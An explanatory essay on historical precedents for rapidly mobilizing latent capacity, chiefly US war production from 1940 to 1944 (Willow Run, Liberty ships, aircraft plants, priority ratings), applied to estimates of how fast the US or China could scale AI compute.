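# Historical precedents for rapid mobilization of latent technological capacity

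## Latent capacity and how to time its mobilization

Latent capacity is the stock of factories, people, money, knowledge or computers that could serve a purpose but do not yet do so. A car factory, for example, has presses, machine tools, a power supply and thousands of workers who can cut and join metal accurately. It makes no aircraft parts, so it adds nothing to aircraft production figures. Yet with new drawings, new tools and some months of work, it could make wing ribs or engine parts in large numbers. Mobilization is the work of putting latent capacity to use, and mobilization time is how long that work takes, from a stated starting date to a stated level of output.

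For most of the twentieth century, how quickly a country could mobilize its latent capacity was a question for war planners. It has come back because governments and companies want to know how quickly a country or developer that is behind in artificial intelligence (AI) could scale up if it really tried.

### Three ways to raise output

The quickest way to mobilize latent capacity is to redirect it, which means using existing equipment for a new purpose with little physical change. If a car firm also makes trucks, it can send them to the army instead of to dealers. Canceling orders and signing new contracts may take days or weeks, but the production line stays as it is.

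Conversion means retooling an existing plant to make something else, as when a car factory switches to aircraft parts. Workers remove the old line, engineers order new tools that another firm has to make, and the first batches are mostly scrapped while people learn. This usually takes months, and for part of that time the factory makes neither cars nor aircraft parts. The time needed depends heavily on how closely the new product resembles the old one.

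New construction is slowest, since the site, the building, the machines and the trained workforce have to come more or less in that order. Economists use the term "time-to-build" for the delay between ordering new capacity and its first production. More money can shorten this delay somewhat by paying for night shifts, a second crane or a place at the front of a supplier's queue. But it can't make concrete cure much faster, and a turbine maker with a full order book can serve one customer sooner only by delaying another.

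Large efforts normally use all three at once, so new output arrives in waves, and a program's first months are a poor guide to the rest. Redirecting gives an early jump that can't be repeated once all the trucks are going to the army. Construction adds a lot of output, but only after a long delay. The size of the early jump depends on spare capacity, meaning plants, workers or machines that are idle or that managers can release from less urgent work.

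### Four dates

People often quote mobilization times without giving the start and end dates. Four dates matter. The alarm date is when an event made leaders think a large effort was needed. The go-ahead date is when they committed money and authority for the full effort. First output is when the first usable product was ready, such as one bomb or one missile on alert. Output at scale is when production neared its peak rate or the planned force was in place.

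A hypothetical country wants 200 long-range missiles. In January 2001 a rival tests one, which alarms the government. Ministers argue and commission studies until January 2003, when the cabinet commits the money and puts someone in charge. By then a laboratory has nearly finished the engine, so the first missile is ready in January 2004. The 200th is ready in January 2006.

| Clock starts at | Clock stops at first output (January 2004) | Clock stops at output at scale (January 2006) |
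|---|---|---|
| Alarm date (January 2001) | 3 years | 5 years |
| Go-ahead date (January 2003) | 1 year | 3 years |

All four figures are correct. Someone who wants to show how fast a determined government can move will call this a one-year effort, while someone who had to wait for the full force will call it a five-year effort. Two people can both say "three years" and mean different things. If the laboratory began work on the engine in 1996, a historian could reasonably say the first missile took eight years.

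Which pair of dates to use depends on the rival. If the rival has already committed its money, the estimate should start at the go-ahead. If it has not yet seen any reason to hurry, the estimate should also include the years of argument before the go-ahead and the chance that the argument never ends.

Examples of durations given without start and end dates are easy to find. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, visited Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. According to Laskey's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*, he told reporters that the Manhattan Project, the wartime program behind those bombs, had come together in two and a half years. That figure is fair for some pairs of dates, but Wright named none, so a listener could not tell whether he was counting from the early research, the decision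 to build full-sized plants or the opening of Los Alamos.

### Three American cases

Most historical arguments about rapid mobilization rely on three American efforts. The earliest is the industrial buildup of 1940 to 1943, when the United States turned a mostly civilian economy into the world's largest producer of munitions. The buildup combined redirecting, conversion and new construction. The government often paid for a plant that a private firm then ran. *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a student essay by Benson Pham in the Hamiltonian Journal, proposes reviving this model for AI.

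The Manhattan Project began with almost none of the factories it needed. Its latent capacity lay in physicists, engineering and chemical firms, electric power and money, and it had to build enormous plants while the science was unfinished. At its peak it took about 0.4 percent of US national output, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

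The last case is the US missile and space programs around Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The main long-range missile programs were already under way by then, while the Apollo program to land people on the Moon came afterwards, so the case helps show how much an alarm adds to work that has already started. Apollo was also a bigger commitment than the bomb project relative to the economy. Berg and Ho put the space agency's peak share of national output at about 0.8 percent, twice the bomb project's.

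All three efforts succeeded, and people remember them partly because they were fast. A time estimate based only on them would probably be too short, so slower, failed and follower programs are an important check.

### Why people who study AI ask the question

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. Developers set those numbers through training, in which computers process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the numbers a little at a time until the model performs well. Running the model means using the finished numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. Training and running a model both need compute, the processing power of specialized chips, which companies house by the thousand in data centers that use a lot of electricity. Analysts measure compute in chips or in operations, the single steps of arithmetic that the chips perform. The total number of operations in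 a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the length of the run in seconds, times the fraction of full speed that the chips actually reach.

Many of the same chips can be used to serve models to customers or for training and research. A company that rents its models to millions of customers therefore holds a reserve, which it could mobilize almost purely by redirecting chips from serving customers to training or research.

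The leader is the country or developer in front, and a follower is one that is behind and trying to catch up. At the end of 2026, the most debated pair is the United States and China. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that American laboratories lead their Chinese counterparts by six to nine months and that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates a similar research lead of a few months, but a compute advantage of about nine to one. Between one leading US laboratory and one Chinese counterpart, Parrack's ratio is only about 3.5 to one.

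A gap in months compares the models each side has now, at its current level of effort. It may be a poor guide to the gap after the follower has committed everything it has. Parrack considers, among other objections, that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. But the leader has latent capacity too, and Parrack's own case depends on it, since a country with several times as many chips as its rival could keep its research below full speed for safety and still have plenty in reserve.

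In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the question that matters is "What would the US-China gap look like if we slowed down?" They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, based on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). This matters for mobilization because a follower can decide to commit its own chips and engineers, but it could lose access to part of what it takes from the leader. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list among open research questions how long an actor would need, from different starting points, to make AI chips at home, build a data center or reach a given level of capability.

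Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the US government, as the leader in AI, could manage by the end of 2027 if it pooled private compute and spent on the scale of the Apollo program. Their numbers date from July 2025 and the industry has changed since, but their reasoning shows how the ways of raising output apply to AI.

The estimate starts from Apollo's peak share of the economy, which would be about $244 billion a year today. It assumes three years of spending at that rate, with a fifth going to costs other than hardware. Each remaining dollar buys 22 billion operations per second, a figure that rises by 30 percent a year. The chips then run for 100 days at 40 percent of full speed, and the total is doubled because a less precise number format lets them work faster. The result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, several thousand times the roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ used to train GPT-4,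 OpenAI's 2023 model.

A problem with the first step is that it treats money as equivalent to chips. Berg and Ho also projected that American buyers would spend around $230 billion a year on AI hardware without the project, so an Apollo-sized budget would buy about as many chips as the whole US market was going to receive. Most of the project's compute would come from diverting chips from other American users, with little new supply, and Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out the effect of this demand on prices.

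Their estimate for pooling alone is smaller and probably more reliable. Putting the country's compute under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it had. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would provide a one-time gain equal to roughly one year of ordinary growth.

Construction times vary more. xAI built its Colossus cluster of chips in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be very impressive, but power plants of more than three gigawatts have taken around five years. Berg and Ho's solution to the power delay was to claim gas-fired plants that utilities already planned to open in 2027, which is another case of redirecting capacity. They also note that money does not remove the delay caused by trial runs. Before a very large training run, developers do a series of smaller ones to find out what breaks,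 and each has to finish before the next can use its results.

### The Manhattan comparison in official use

American officials have adopted the bomb program as their model for AI, at least in what they say. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" the first recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 members voted for the report. The program would aim to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The commission asked Congress for multiyear contracting authority and funds for AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which marks top national priority. Berg and Ho point out that the Manhattan Project had a similar power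 to have its orders filled ahead of others.

Wright took up the comparison the following February, at Los Alamos and again at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee laboratory that also dates from the bomb program. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* reports that he called there for a "Manhattan Project 2". In a statement the same day, Wright said the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project" (Department of Energy, *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab*, 2025). By July, a social media post reported in The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* had called the AI race "the second Manhattan project".

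In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up science with AI. The White House compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The four dates are useful here because the order came with no defined budget, as Scientific American noted at the time, so its signing was an announcement and hardly a go-ahead. In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, and federal commitments passed $5 billion, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese account of the program. On a generous reading, the go-ahead came then, eight months after the order. Even so, those commitments are far smaller than the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy, which would be about $122 billion a year now, on Berg and Ho's figures. Pham also observes that Genesis is a scientific platform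 for government laboratories, with no means of coordinating industry.

So the official comparison conveys urgency and ambition but almost nothing about duration. Scholars have criticized it on other grounds (e.g., Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

### What an estimate has to answer

Using these precedents to estimate how many months or years a mobilization will take requires answering five questions. Their order matters because urgency, the most memorable part of each story, explains little until one knows what capacity already existed.

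1. What was already in place on the starting date? In the invented missile program, the nearly finished engine accounts for most of the one-year figure. A follower without such an engine should not expect to match it.
2. Which step was slowest? Extra money spent on any other step leaves the end date where it was. For AI the slow step might be chips, electricity or the sequence of trial runs, and it need not be the same one for every country.
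3. Who could give orders? Command authority is the legal and practical power to decide what others produce, and in what order. Without it, a country's latent capacity may belong to firms that have other plans.
4. What prompted the effort? The answer fixes the alarm date. It also shows whether a follower has had a comparable fright, or would need one before it committed much.
5. Did people know the technical route? A known route is a state of knowledge in which the remaining problems are defined well enough for many teams to work on them at once. Where the route is unknown, a government can hire ten times the engineers and still wait for one of them to have the right idea.

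## US munitions output from 1940 to 1943

American factories made $2.8 billion worth of munitions in 1940 and $56.4 billion worth in 1943, about twenty times as much. These figures cover weapons, ammunition, ships, aircraft, vehicles and equipment such as radios. They were compiled by statisticians at the War Production Board, the agency that oversaw war industry from January 1942. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) compares them with estimates by the economists Simon Kuznets and John Kendrick.

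| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions output, War Production Board ($ billion, 1943 unit costs) | 2.8 | 8.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |
| Multiple of the year before | – | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| War output adjusted for inefficiency, Kuznets ($ billion) | 1.7 | 7.4 | 28.7 | 48.2 | – |
| National security spending as a share of GDP, Kendrick | 2.2% | 9.3% | 29.8% | 42.1% | 44.7% |

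US munitions output tripled from 1940 to 1941, but was still only 15 percent of its 1943 level. It grew by the largest multiple in 1942 and by the largest dollar amount in 1943, when it rose by $24.8 billion, compared with $23.1 billion the year before. Growth almost stopped after 1943.

Yearly totals don't show the month in which the trend changed, so Landon-Lane and Rockoff ran statistical tests on the board's monthly index. Growth in total output sped up in January 1942, the month after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and brought the United States into the war, and output began to slip in December 1943. Between those dates, output rose almost seven times as fast per month as it had before. By July 1943 it had reached 86 percent of its wartime maximum.

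### Why the dollar figures need care

Measuring total munitions output requires a common unit for goods as different as rifles and bombers. In peacetime economists use market prices, but many wartime contracts were "cost-plus": the government repaid a firm's costs and added a fee. The price of a tank under such a contract therefore partly reflected its manufacturer's waste. The products also kept changing, so a fighter built in 1944 was usually better than one with the same name built in 1942.

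The board's statisticians dealt with the price problem by holding prices fixed. They multiplied the number of each item by its unit cost in a single month, usually August 1943, and added up the results:

Output in month *t* = Σ (August 1943 unit cost of item *i* × number of item *i* made in month *t*)

Boeing needed more than 140,000 hours of labor to assemble one B-17 bomber in 1941 and fewer than 20,000 by 1944. Valuing output at fixed prices counts both bombers equally. This suits a study of mobilization time, which is concerned with how many weapons factories produced rather than what they cost to make.

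Kuznets tried to value war output by the standards of peacetime industry. He estimated that in the first half of 1943 war industries were about 75 percent as efficient as comparable civilian industries had been in 1939, and he thought the gap had been wider at the start. Landon-Lane and Rockoff illustrate the gap by comparing a new tank factory with a farm-tractor factory whose managers had had years to work out the best methods.

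His preferred series, which also values goods at product prices instead of resource costs, lowers war output for 1943 from $81.3 billion to $48.2 billion. It lowers the early years proportionally more, so output rises about 28-fold from 1940 to 1943 instead of 20-fold. Kuznets made clear that the adjustment rests on a lot of conjecture. A 20-fold rise is probably a fair round estimate, and perhaps a low one.

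### What was spare in 1940

In 1940 the United States had a great deal of industrial capacity, but very little of it could make weapons. According to *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, the Great Depression had cut manufacturing output by a third but left much of the capacity standing. In the late 1930s steel mills made less than half their 1929 tonnage. Carmakers built almost three million cars in 1939, and their industry directly or indirectly employed one American in twenty.

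Millions of people were also out of work, which made fast growth easier. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that, from January 1942 until output peaked, munitions output grew faster in months that followed higher unemployment. They estimated that halving the number of unemployed people reduced monthly growth by nearly six percentage points. Some of that may be coincidence, since unemployment was falling over the same months in which growth would have slowed anyway.

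*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023), a study of wartime aircraft plants, notes that the economy was close to full employment by late 1941, so little of this slack remained. From then on, more munitions had to come from people who left civilian jobs, people who had not worked before, and higher output per worker. Employment in the munitions industries rose 2.3-fold, from 4.4 million in September 1940 to 10.2 million in September 1943, while munitions output per worker rose nearly eightfold. Many of those 4.4 million people must still have been making civilian goods in 1940, so much of the eightfold rise probably reflects the switch from civilian goods to munitions rather than better methods.

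Weapons plants were scarce from the beginning. In July 1940 the entire munitions industry could make 30 tons of smokeless powder and 12 tons of TNT a day, which Hacker puts at less than a tenth of what a single plant would make during the war. Around 80 percent of the machine tools (the lathes, presses and milling machines that shape metal) in government arsenals were more than 18 years old. Machine tools were scarce everywhere because every new plant needed them at once. The aircraft-engine industry grew from about 1.7 million square feet of factory floor before the war to 75 million by the end of it.

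Aluminum was also short, although a board that Roosevelt set up in August 1939 had reported that the country did not need to expand its aluminum or steel capacity. A B-17 contained about ten tons of aluminum. Alcoa, the dominant producer, drew criticism for expanding too slowly until 1941, then tripled its output by 1943 once government contracts had removed most of the risk. Even an inventory of latent capacity compiled by people who know industry well can therefore be badly wrong about which input will run out.

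Between the wars, Army officers also surveyed factories to find out what each could make, and over 90 percent of wartime ordnance contracts went to firms they had surveyed. After Congress approved the money in 1938, the Army placed small "educational orders" with almost 300 companies so that they could practice making difficult items. Winchester later estimated that its order for the M1 rifle had saved a year in expanding production.

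### British and French orders

Foreign governments started the expansion of the American aircraft industry. In 1938, according to Hacker, allied purchases of American aircraft were five times those of the US government. By 1940 Britain and France had ordered more than 6,000 planes for about $573 million. They had also put $72 million into American aircraft factories, and French money doubled the floor space at engine maker Pratt & Whitney's Connecticut works. Employment in the industry tripled between 1938 and 1940.

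Manufacturers still needed around two years to fill the early orders, and Hacker notes that they had delivered only a fraction of the planes when Germany invaded France in May 1940. The orders came too late for France, but they left the United States with larger plants, trained workers, and managers who had already been through one expansion. They may have brought later aircraft production forward by about a year. Measuring mobilization time from 1940 leaves out this earlier expansion.

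### Government money for new plants

Private firms were reluctant to build munitions plants. A plant that fills artillery shells has almost no peacetime customers, and after the First World War Congress had investigated arms makers as "merchants of death". In a poll that Hacker cites, 59 percent of businessmen were hesitant to go into defense work in 1940.

The government paid for the munitions plants and kept ownership, while private companies ran them. The Army and Navy built ammunition plants directly. For aircraft, engines and metals, the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal finance agency, often paid for the building and tools and leased them to a manufacturer. If the war ended early, the government rather than the manufacturer would be left with an empty factory. By the end of the war, the federal government owned about 90 percent of US aircraft manufacturing capacity.

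The Munitions Program of June 1940 provided $6 billion to equip 1.2 million soldiers and to build Army plants that could equip four million. DuPont won a $26 million contract for a powder plant that summer, and contractors had started work on 22 plants by the end of the year. Through 1942 the Army's Ordnance Department spent around $3 billion on more than 60 plants. It chose operators for their management and finances, even if they had never handled explosives, so Quaker Oats and Procter & Gamble ran plants that loaded shells and bombs.

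Contractors took nine months on average to build a shell-loading plant. No British ordnance plant had gone up in less than a year.

Building on this scale meant less output at first. The steel, tools and workers used for new plants could instead have helped existing ones run at full capacity, which would have produced more shells in 1941 but fewer in 1943. Critics attacked the Army for building new powder and shell plants before it had fully used the old ones, until Pearl Harbor ended the criticism. By then, 57 percent of the War Department's new plant construction was complete. The main phase of construction ended in the summer of 1942, and weapons output surged over the following months.

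### Aircraft from order to delivery

On May 16, 1940, six days after Germany invaded France and the Low Countries, Roosevelt called for the United States to build 50,000 aircraft a year. According to Hacker, the military then had to work out how many of each type and model it needed before manufacturers could plan. Meanwhile, Congress was debating limits on profits and the tax treatment of new factories. A hundred days after the speech, the government had ordered 343 aircraft.

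The next step after contracts was building plants. Ilzetzki found that the floor space in use at an aircraft plant closely tracked what had been spent on buildings nine months earlier. In Ilzetzki's 2024 online appendix, after allowing for lasting differences between plants and for industry-wide growth, spending to date had no relation to floor space in the same month but a clear one to floor space nine months later.

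Factory space was of little use without the right tools. Before the war, workers built planes in small numbers, largely by hand, and foremen kept much of the necessary information in their heads. A car of the time had around 5,000 parts, while the B-25 medium bomber had about 165,000, excluding engines and instruments. When Ford prepared to build the larger B-24, its engineers found that drawings existed for only about 80 percent of the aircraft, and they turned the original 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000. Ford also made aircraft engines at an existing car plant, where it already had only a tenth of the tools it needed.

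Employment in airframe plants, which built all of an aircraft except its engines and propellers, rose from 59,000 in 1940 to 939,000 in 1943. Firms hired inexperienced people before they needed them, and experienced workers spent much of their time teaching. Landon-Lane and Rockoff give this as one reason output per hour was low in 1942.

Most aircraft models took two to three years to go from the start of design to the fifth aircraft, and more than another year to go from the fifth to the 500th. Nearly every type the United States built in large numbers was therefore in design before June 1940. If the country had waited until then to start designing, it would have had few modern bombers before 1944.

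Aircraft output peaked in March 1944, and that year the industry built about twice the 50,000 planes Roosevelt had called for, Ilzetzki notes. Shortages of factories and machine tools limited production at first, then shortages of materials, and finally shortages of labor. By 1944 the military had begun to cut its orders, so the peak partly reflects military demand and does not show the most the industry could have built.

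### Willow Run

The best-known American aircraft plant is Willow Run, which Ford built outside Detroit to make B-24s. Ford broke ground on bare farmland in April 1941, and the first bomber flew out in September 1942, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *Video Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Parts of the plant were in production by September 1941, according to a longer version of the museum page *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

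Accounts disagree about when Ford finished its first bomber. Don Sherman, in the Belleville Area Independent, dates it to August 1942, while *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame*, in The Washtenaw Voice, puts it within 14 months of groundbreaking, which would be June. Some writers may be dating its completion and others its first flight or delivery. By these accounts, Ford went from a field to a finished bomber in 14 to 17 months.

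Reaching full rate took longer. Sherman reports that the plant built 56 bombers in all of 1942, 31 in January 1943 and 190 in June 1943. In April 1944 it built 453 in 468 working hours, or about one an hour, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. The museum's page on the 6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant says Ford had reached that rate by March. Either date is about three years after groundbreaking, and more than half of that time came after the first bomber.

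Ford's method caused part of the delay at Willow Run, which critics called "Will it Run". The company had made cars cheaply by fixing the design and then building expensive tools that did one job very fast. At the plant, a 70-foot fixture held the center section of the wing while machines performed nearly 100 operations within hours. Consolidated, the firm that designed the B-24, had needed 19 days and 10,000 hours of labor for the same work, according to Sherman. But the Army issued eight design changes between September 1940 and December 1941, and each could mean rebuilding tools and rearranging the line.

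The Army eventually worked around the problem by accepting standard aircraft and sending them to separate modification centers for the latest changes. This kept production lines moving, but workers at the centers often made changes by hand, outdoors, that a factory could have made in a fraction of the time.

Ford's Willow Run plant completed its 6,000th B-24 in September 1944, and Ford planned to reach 650 a month. The government then cut its orders sharply because it needed the longer-range B-29, which other plants were building. Willow Run made 8,685 B-24s in total, including 1,893 kits of parts for assembly elsewhere. That is a success by most standards, but the plant had run at full rate for only a few months before the military stopped wanting everything it could make.

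Willow Run is an extreme case because the building, the product and much of the workforce were all new to Ford, and several established aircraft makers reached volume production faster. It is still a useful warning about conversion, because Ford was slow to reach volume production despite knowing more about it than almost any other firm.

The military could buy trucks straight from civilian production lines, so supplying them was mostly a matter of redirecting existing capacity. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found no change of trend, at Pearl Harbor or any other time, in the index covering trucks and combat vehicles. It rose steadily from 1940, at first about three times as fast per month as the aircraft index, whose growth sped up more than eightfold in January 1942. The vehicle index also includes tanks, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the difference between redirecting capacity and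 building it.

### Learning on the job: Liberty ships

Output per worker at a new plant usually rises as workers get used to the job. The standard example is the Liberty ship, an all-welded cargo ship ordered by the US Maritime Commission. Thompson (1999) reports in *The Liberty Ship Miracle* that sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of them over four years, by far the largest production run of any class of ship. Between December 1941 and December 1944, the labor needed to build each ship fell by 55 percent.

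Economists often describe such gains with a learning curve:

Hours for the *n*th ship = hours for the first ship × *n*^(−*b*)

Here *b* measures how fast people learn. Under this formula, every doubling of total output cuts the hours by the same percentage. If each doubling saves 20 percent, the second ship takes 80 percent as long as the first, the fourth takes 64 percent and the eighth about 51 percent. The next 20 percent saving would require eight more ships, and the one after that sixteen more. Early gains look large partly because productivity starts so low.

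Labor hours are a better measure here than the days a hull spent on the slipway. Thompson notes that the yards built much of each ship elsewhere and joined the sections on the slipway. That method frees the slipway sooner even if the total work stays the same.

Some of the improvement came from better equipment and lower ship quality rather than from learning. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Thompson used investment records from the National Archives and found that estimates of learning changed noticeably once he accounted for new capital. He also found that yards achieved part of the measured gain by sacrificing quality. His 1997 draft had put this more strongly. At Calship, one of the largest yards, rising output per worker coincided with more capital per worker and a greater chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten the crew.

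Long production runs helped as well. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite interviews with former destroyer-yard workers who remembered using standard templates to cut parts. Across the Maritime Commission's yards, output per hour fell at first, while recruits were learning and few ships were finished, and began to rise steadily only toward the end of 1942.

For manufacturing as a whole, the war years look much less efficient. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, an article in the Economic History Review, found that total factor productivity, or output per unit of labor and capital combined, fell by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944, a total loss of about a tenth. In a related paper, the economist Alexander Field argues that wartime mass production had little relevance to the postwar economy, because the country never again made that mix of goods under those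 conditions.

This is compatible with rapid learning in shipyards and aircraft plants. A new bomber plant can double its efficiency and still be less efficient than the car plant its workers came from, much as in Kuznets's tank factory example. Mobilization planners should expect output per worker to drop at first, even with good workers.

### Which aircraft plants improved most

The classic learning-curve studies don't clearly separate cause from effect. They found that plants with more cumulative output were more productive and concluded that experience was the reason, but the military may have given more orders to plants that were already productive. Ilzetzki's one-page summary of the aircraft study reports signs of this problem in the older method. Plants that later gained more experience were already more productive months earlier.

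*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024), the published version of the study, used newly digitized archives to get around the problem. The data come from monthly reports that every aircraft manufacturer had to file with the Army Air Forces. In the 2023 version, they cover 61 plants and 83 models, in 204 plant-model combinations. Each report gave the direct labor hours spent on the last plane delivered that month, including work on its subassemblies. The reports also recorded floor space and the number of people on each shift, so Ilzetzki could tell how intensively each plant used its buildings.

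To separate the effect of demand from that of a plant's own ability, Ilzetzki sorted aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers, and predicted each production line's output from all other plants' output of the same type. These predictions served as an instrument, a source of variation in orders unrelated to how good a particular plant was. When the military decided that bombers needed fighter escorts, for example, orders rose at fighter plants whether or not they were efficient. Ilzetzki then compared how productivity changed over the following months in lines with larger and smaller predicted increases in output, after accounting for the calendar month, lasting differences between lines and six months of earlier production.

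The 2023 version reports that 1 percent more demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. Plants that were already using their capacity heavily gained 60 to 100 percent more than plants with spare capacity. Managers in the busy plants were more likely to adopt production-line methods, sent more work to outside suppliers, and were better at holding down absenteeism. Ilzetzki's explanation is that a manager whose plant is already full has to find a better way of working to meet a new order, while one with an idle night shift can staff that shift instead.

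The pattern over time fits this explanation. At the end of 1942, the median plant was running at 52 percent of its round-the-clock capacity, well above the usual peacetime rate of around 35 percent. That figure fell through 1943 while output surged.

The average effect looks more secure than the difference between busy and slack plants. When Ilzetzki also allowed for plant age, the statistic that measures the instrument's strength fell to about 3, and economists usually want at least 10. The method compares plants in the same month, so it can't measure improvements that reached every plant at once. Scaling up "a third of a percent" to explain the whole national increase would therefore be a mistake.

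The result suggests that a shortage of capacity doesn't set a fixed limit on how fast a country can mobilize, because people under pressure find ways to produce more in the same building. Multiplying the number of plants by their output on the starting date will probably underestimate output in later years.

### How long the buildup took

The best alarm date is May 1940, when Germany invaded France, although the Munich crisis of 1938 had already led to some new spending. The Munitions Program of June 1940 gave the go-ahead for new plants. December 1941 is a second possible go-ahead date, because the federal government took full wartime powers only after Pearl Harbor. First output is hard to define because the United States was already making some weapons. A reasonable choice is the end of 1941, by which time the Army was operating at least one new ammunition plant of every essential type.

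| Clock starts at | New ammunition plants of every essential type running (end of 1941) | Total munitions output at its peak (late 1943) | Aircraft output at its peak (March 1944) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, May 1940 | 19 months | About 3½ years | 3 years 10 months |
| Go-ahead for new plants, June 1940 | 18 months | About 3½ years | 3 years 9 months |
| Entry into the war, December 1941 | Less than a month | About 2 years | 2 years 3 months |

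For most of the 1930s, Army planners assumed that mobilization would take 18 months. That was about right for producing the first munitions but far too short for producing them at scale. Officials made a better estimate in the autumn of 1941, when they added up what was needed to defeat Germany and Japan and projected that industry could deliver it by the spring of 1944.

Measuring from Pearl Harbor gives a figure of two years, which makes the mobilization look fastest but is the least useful for estimating how long a follower would take. By then, more than half of the Army's new plant construction was complete, and the aircraft designs and many of the trained workers were in place. The sudden rise in output in January 1942 is also hard to interpret, because Pearl Harbor brought urgency, new money and, from February, an end to civilian car production just as plants from the 1940 program were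 opening. June 1940 is a better starting point for a follower with no plants under construction, and an earlier date is better for one without a finished design.

Equipping new plants and raising their output was the slowest step. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that time-to-build may explain the delay in munitions output without blaming the wartime agencies, and the difference between trucks and bombers supports this explanation. Constructing the building was often quicker, taking about nine months for a shell-loading plant. At Willow Run, Ford needed up to 17 months to produce one bomber and then at least another 18 to reach one an hour, while its engineers changed the tools, the Army changed the aircraft and thousands of new workers learned to rivet.

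## Whether central control sped up US war production

Roosevelt created a series of federal agencies to direct industry while US munitions output was rising, and many historians concluded that output surged because the federal government finally took control. If they are right, a follower with strong command authority could hope to mobilize much faster than one without it. However, Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the most celebrated form of control came too late to have caused the surge.

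### Six agencies in four years

Bernard Baruch, the financier who had run the War Industries Board in the First World War, argued between the wars that a single all-powerful bureau should direct a war economy. Army planners wrote mobilization plans along similar lines. Gropman, in *Industrial Mobilization*, notes that the 1939 version was only 18 pages long and assumed that mobilization would not begin until the country declared war. Roosevelt did not use the plan and instead built up authority piece by piece. Unions, farm groups and many of his own supporters opposed the plan, big industrialists disliked government control, and he doubted that Congress would pass the necessary laws.

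| Agency | Created | Powers and limits |
|---|---|---|
| War Resources Board | August 1939 | Studied mobilization and recommended an all-powerful agency; Roosevelt dissolved it in November |
| National Defense Advisory Commission | May 1940 | Seven advisers with no leader, who could persuade firms but not give orders |
| Office of Production Management | January 1941 | Issued priority ratings and restricted some materials, but had little control over civilian production |
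| Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | August 1941 | Set priorities across military and civilian needs; officials kept appealing its decisions to the president |
| War Production Board | January 1942 | Held the president's powers over industry and materials, but left contracts to the armed services |
| Office of War Mobilization | May 1943 | Settled disputes among all the other agencies |

The lines of command were sometimes absurd. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, shared the leadership of the Office of Production Management with the union leader Sidney Hillman, because Roosevelt refused to name a single head. Roosevelt then made Donald Nelson, an executive from the retailer Sears, director of the new Supply Priorities and Allocations Board. Knudsen outranked Nelson as a member of that board, but Nelson had to give orders to Knudsen's office to carry out the board's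 decisions.

The War Production Board was supposed to end this confusion by giving all its powers to Nelson. He could compel any producer to accept a war order. He could also have taken over military contracting, but he chose not to. *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of the wartime administration, explains that he feared slowing production, which had already reached $2.2 billion a month. A Senate committee under Harry Truman later concluded that he had given away powers he needed. Landon-Lane and Rockoff are more forgiving because the board had no staff who could evaluate so many contracts.

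In May 1943 Roosevelt gave one official authority that lasted. James Byrnes, who had left the Supreme Court to run economic stabilization, became head of the Office of War Mobilization. He worked from the White House with a staff of ten, compared with about 20,000 at the War Production Board. He left the work to the existing agencies and ruled on their disputes. When the Navy tried to go over his head, Roosevelt forwarded its memos to Byrnes to answer. This arrangement seems to have worked much better than the earlier ones, but munitions output was only months from its peak when it began, so it can't explain the growth in output.

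### Why a top priority stopped meaning much

Officials gave each contract a priority rating made up of a letter and a number, and suppliers had to fill A-1 orders before A-2 orders, and so on. The "DX" rating that the congressional commission wanted for AI supplies is a modern version of this system.

Nothing limited the number of contracts that could have the top rating, A-1. An official who rated a contract too low might be blamed if it was late, while one who rated it too high risked very little. Prime contractors, the firms that dealt directly with the government, could also rate the orders they placed with subcontractors, and they had the same incentive to rate them too high. Before long so many orders were A-1 that a steel mill could not use the rating to decide which to fill first. The rating had become a "hunting license", which allowed a firm to look for steel with no assurance of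 finding it. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later they had to add still higher ratings.

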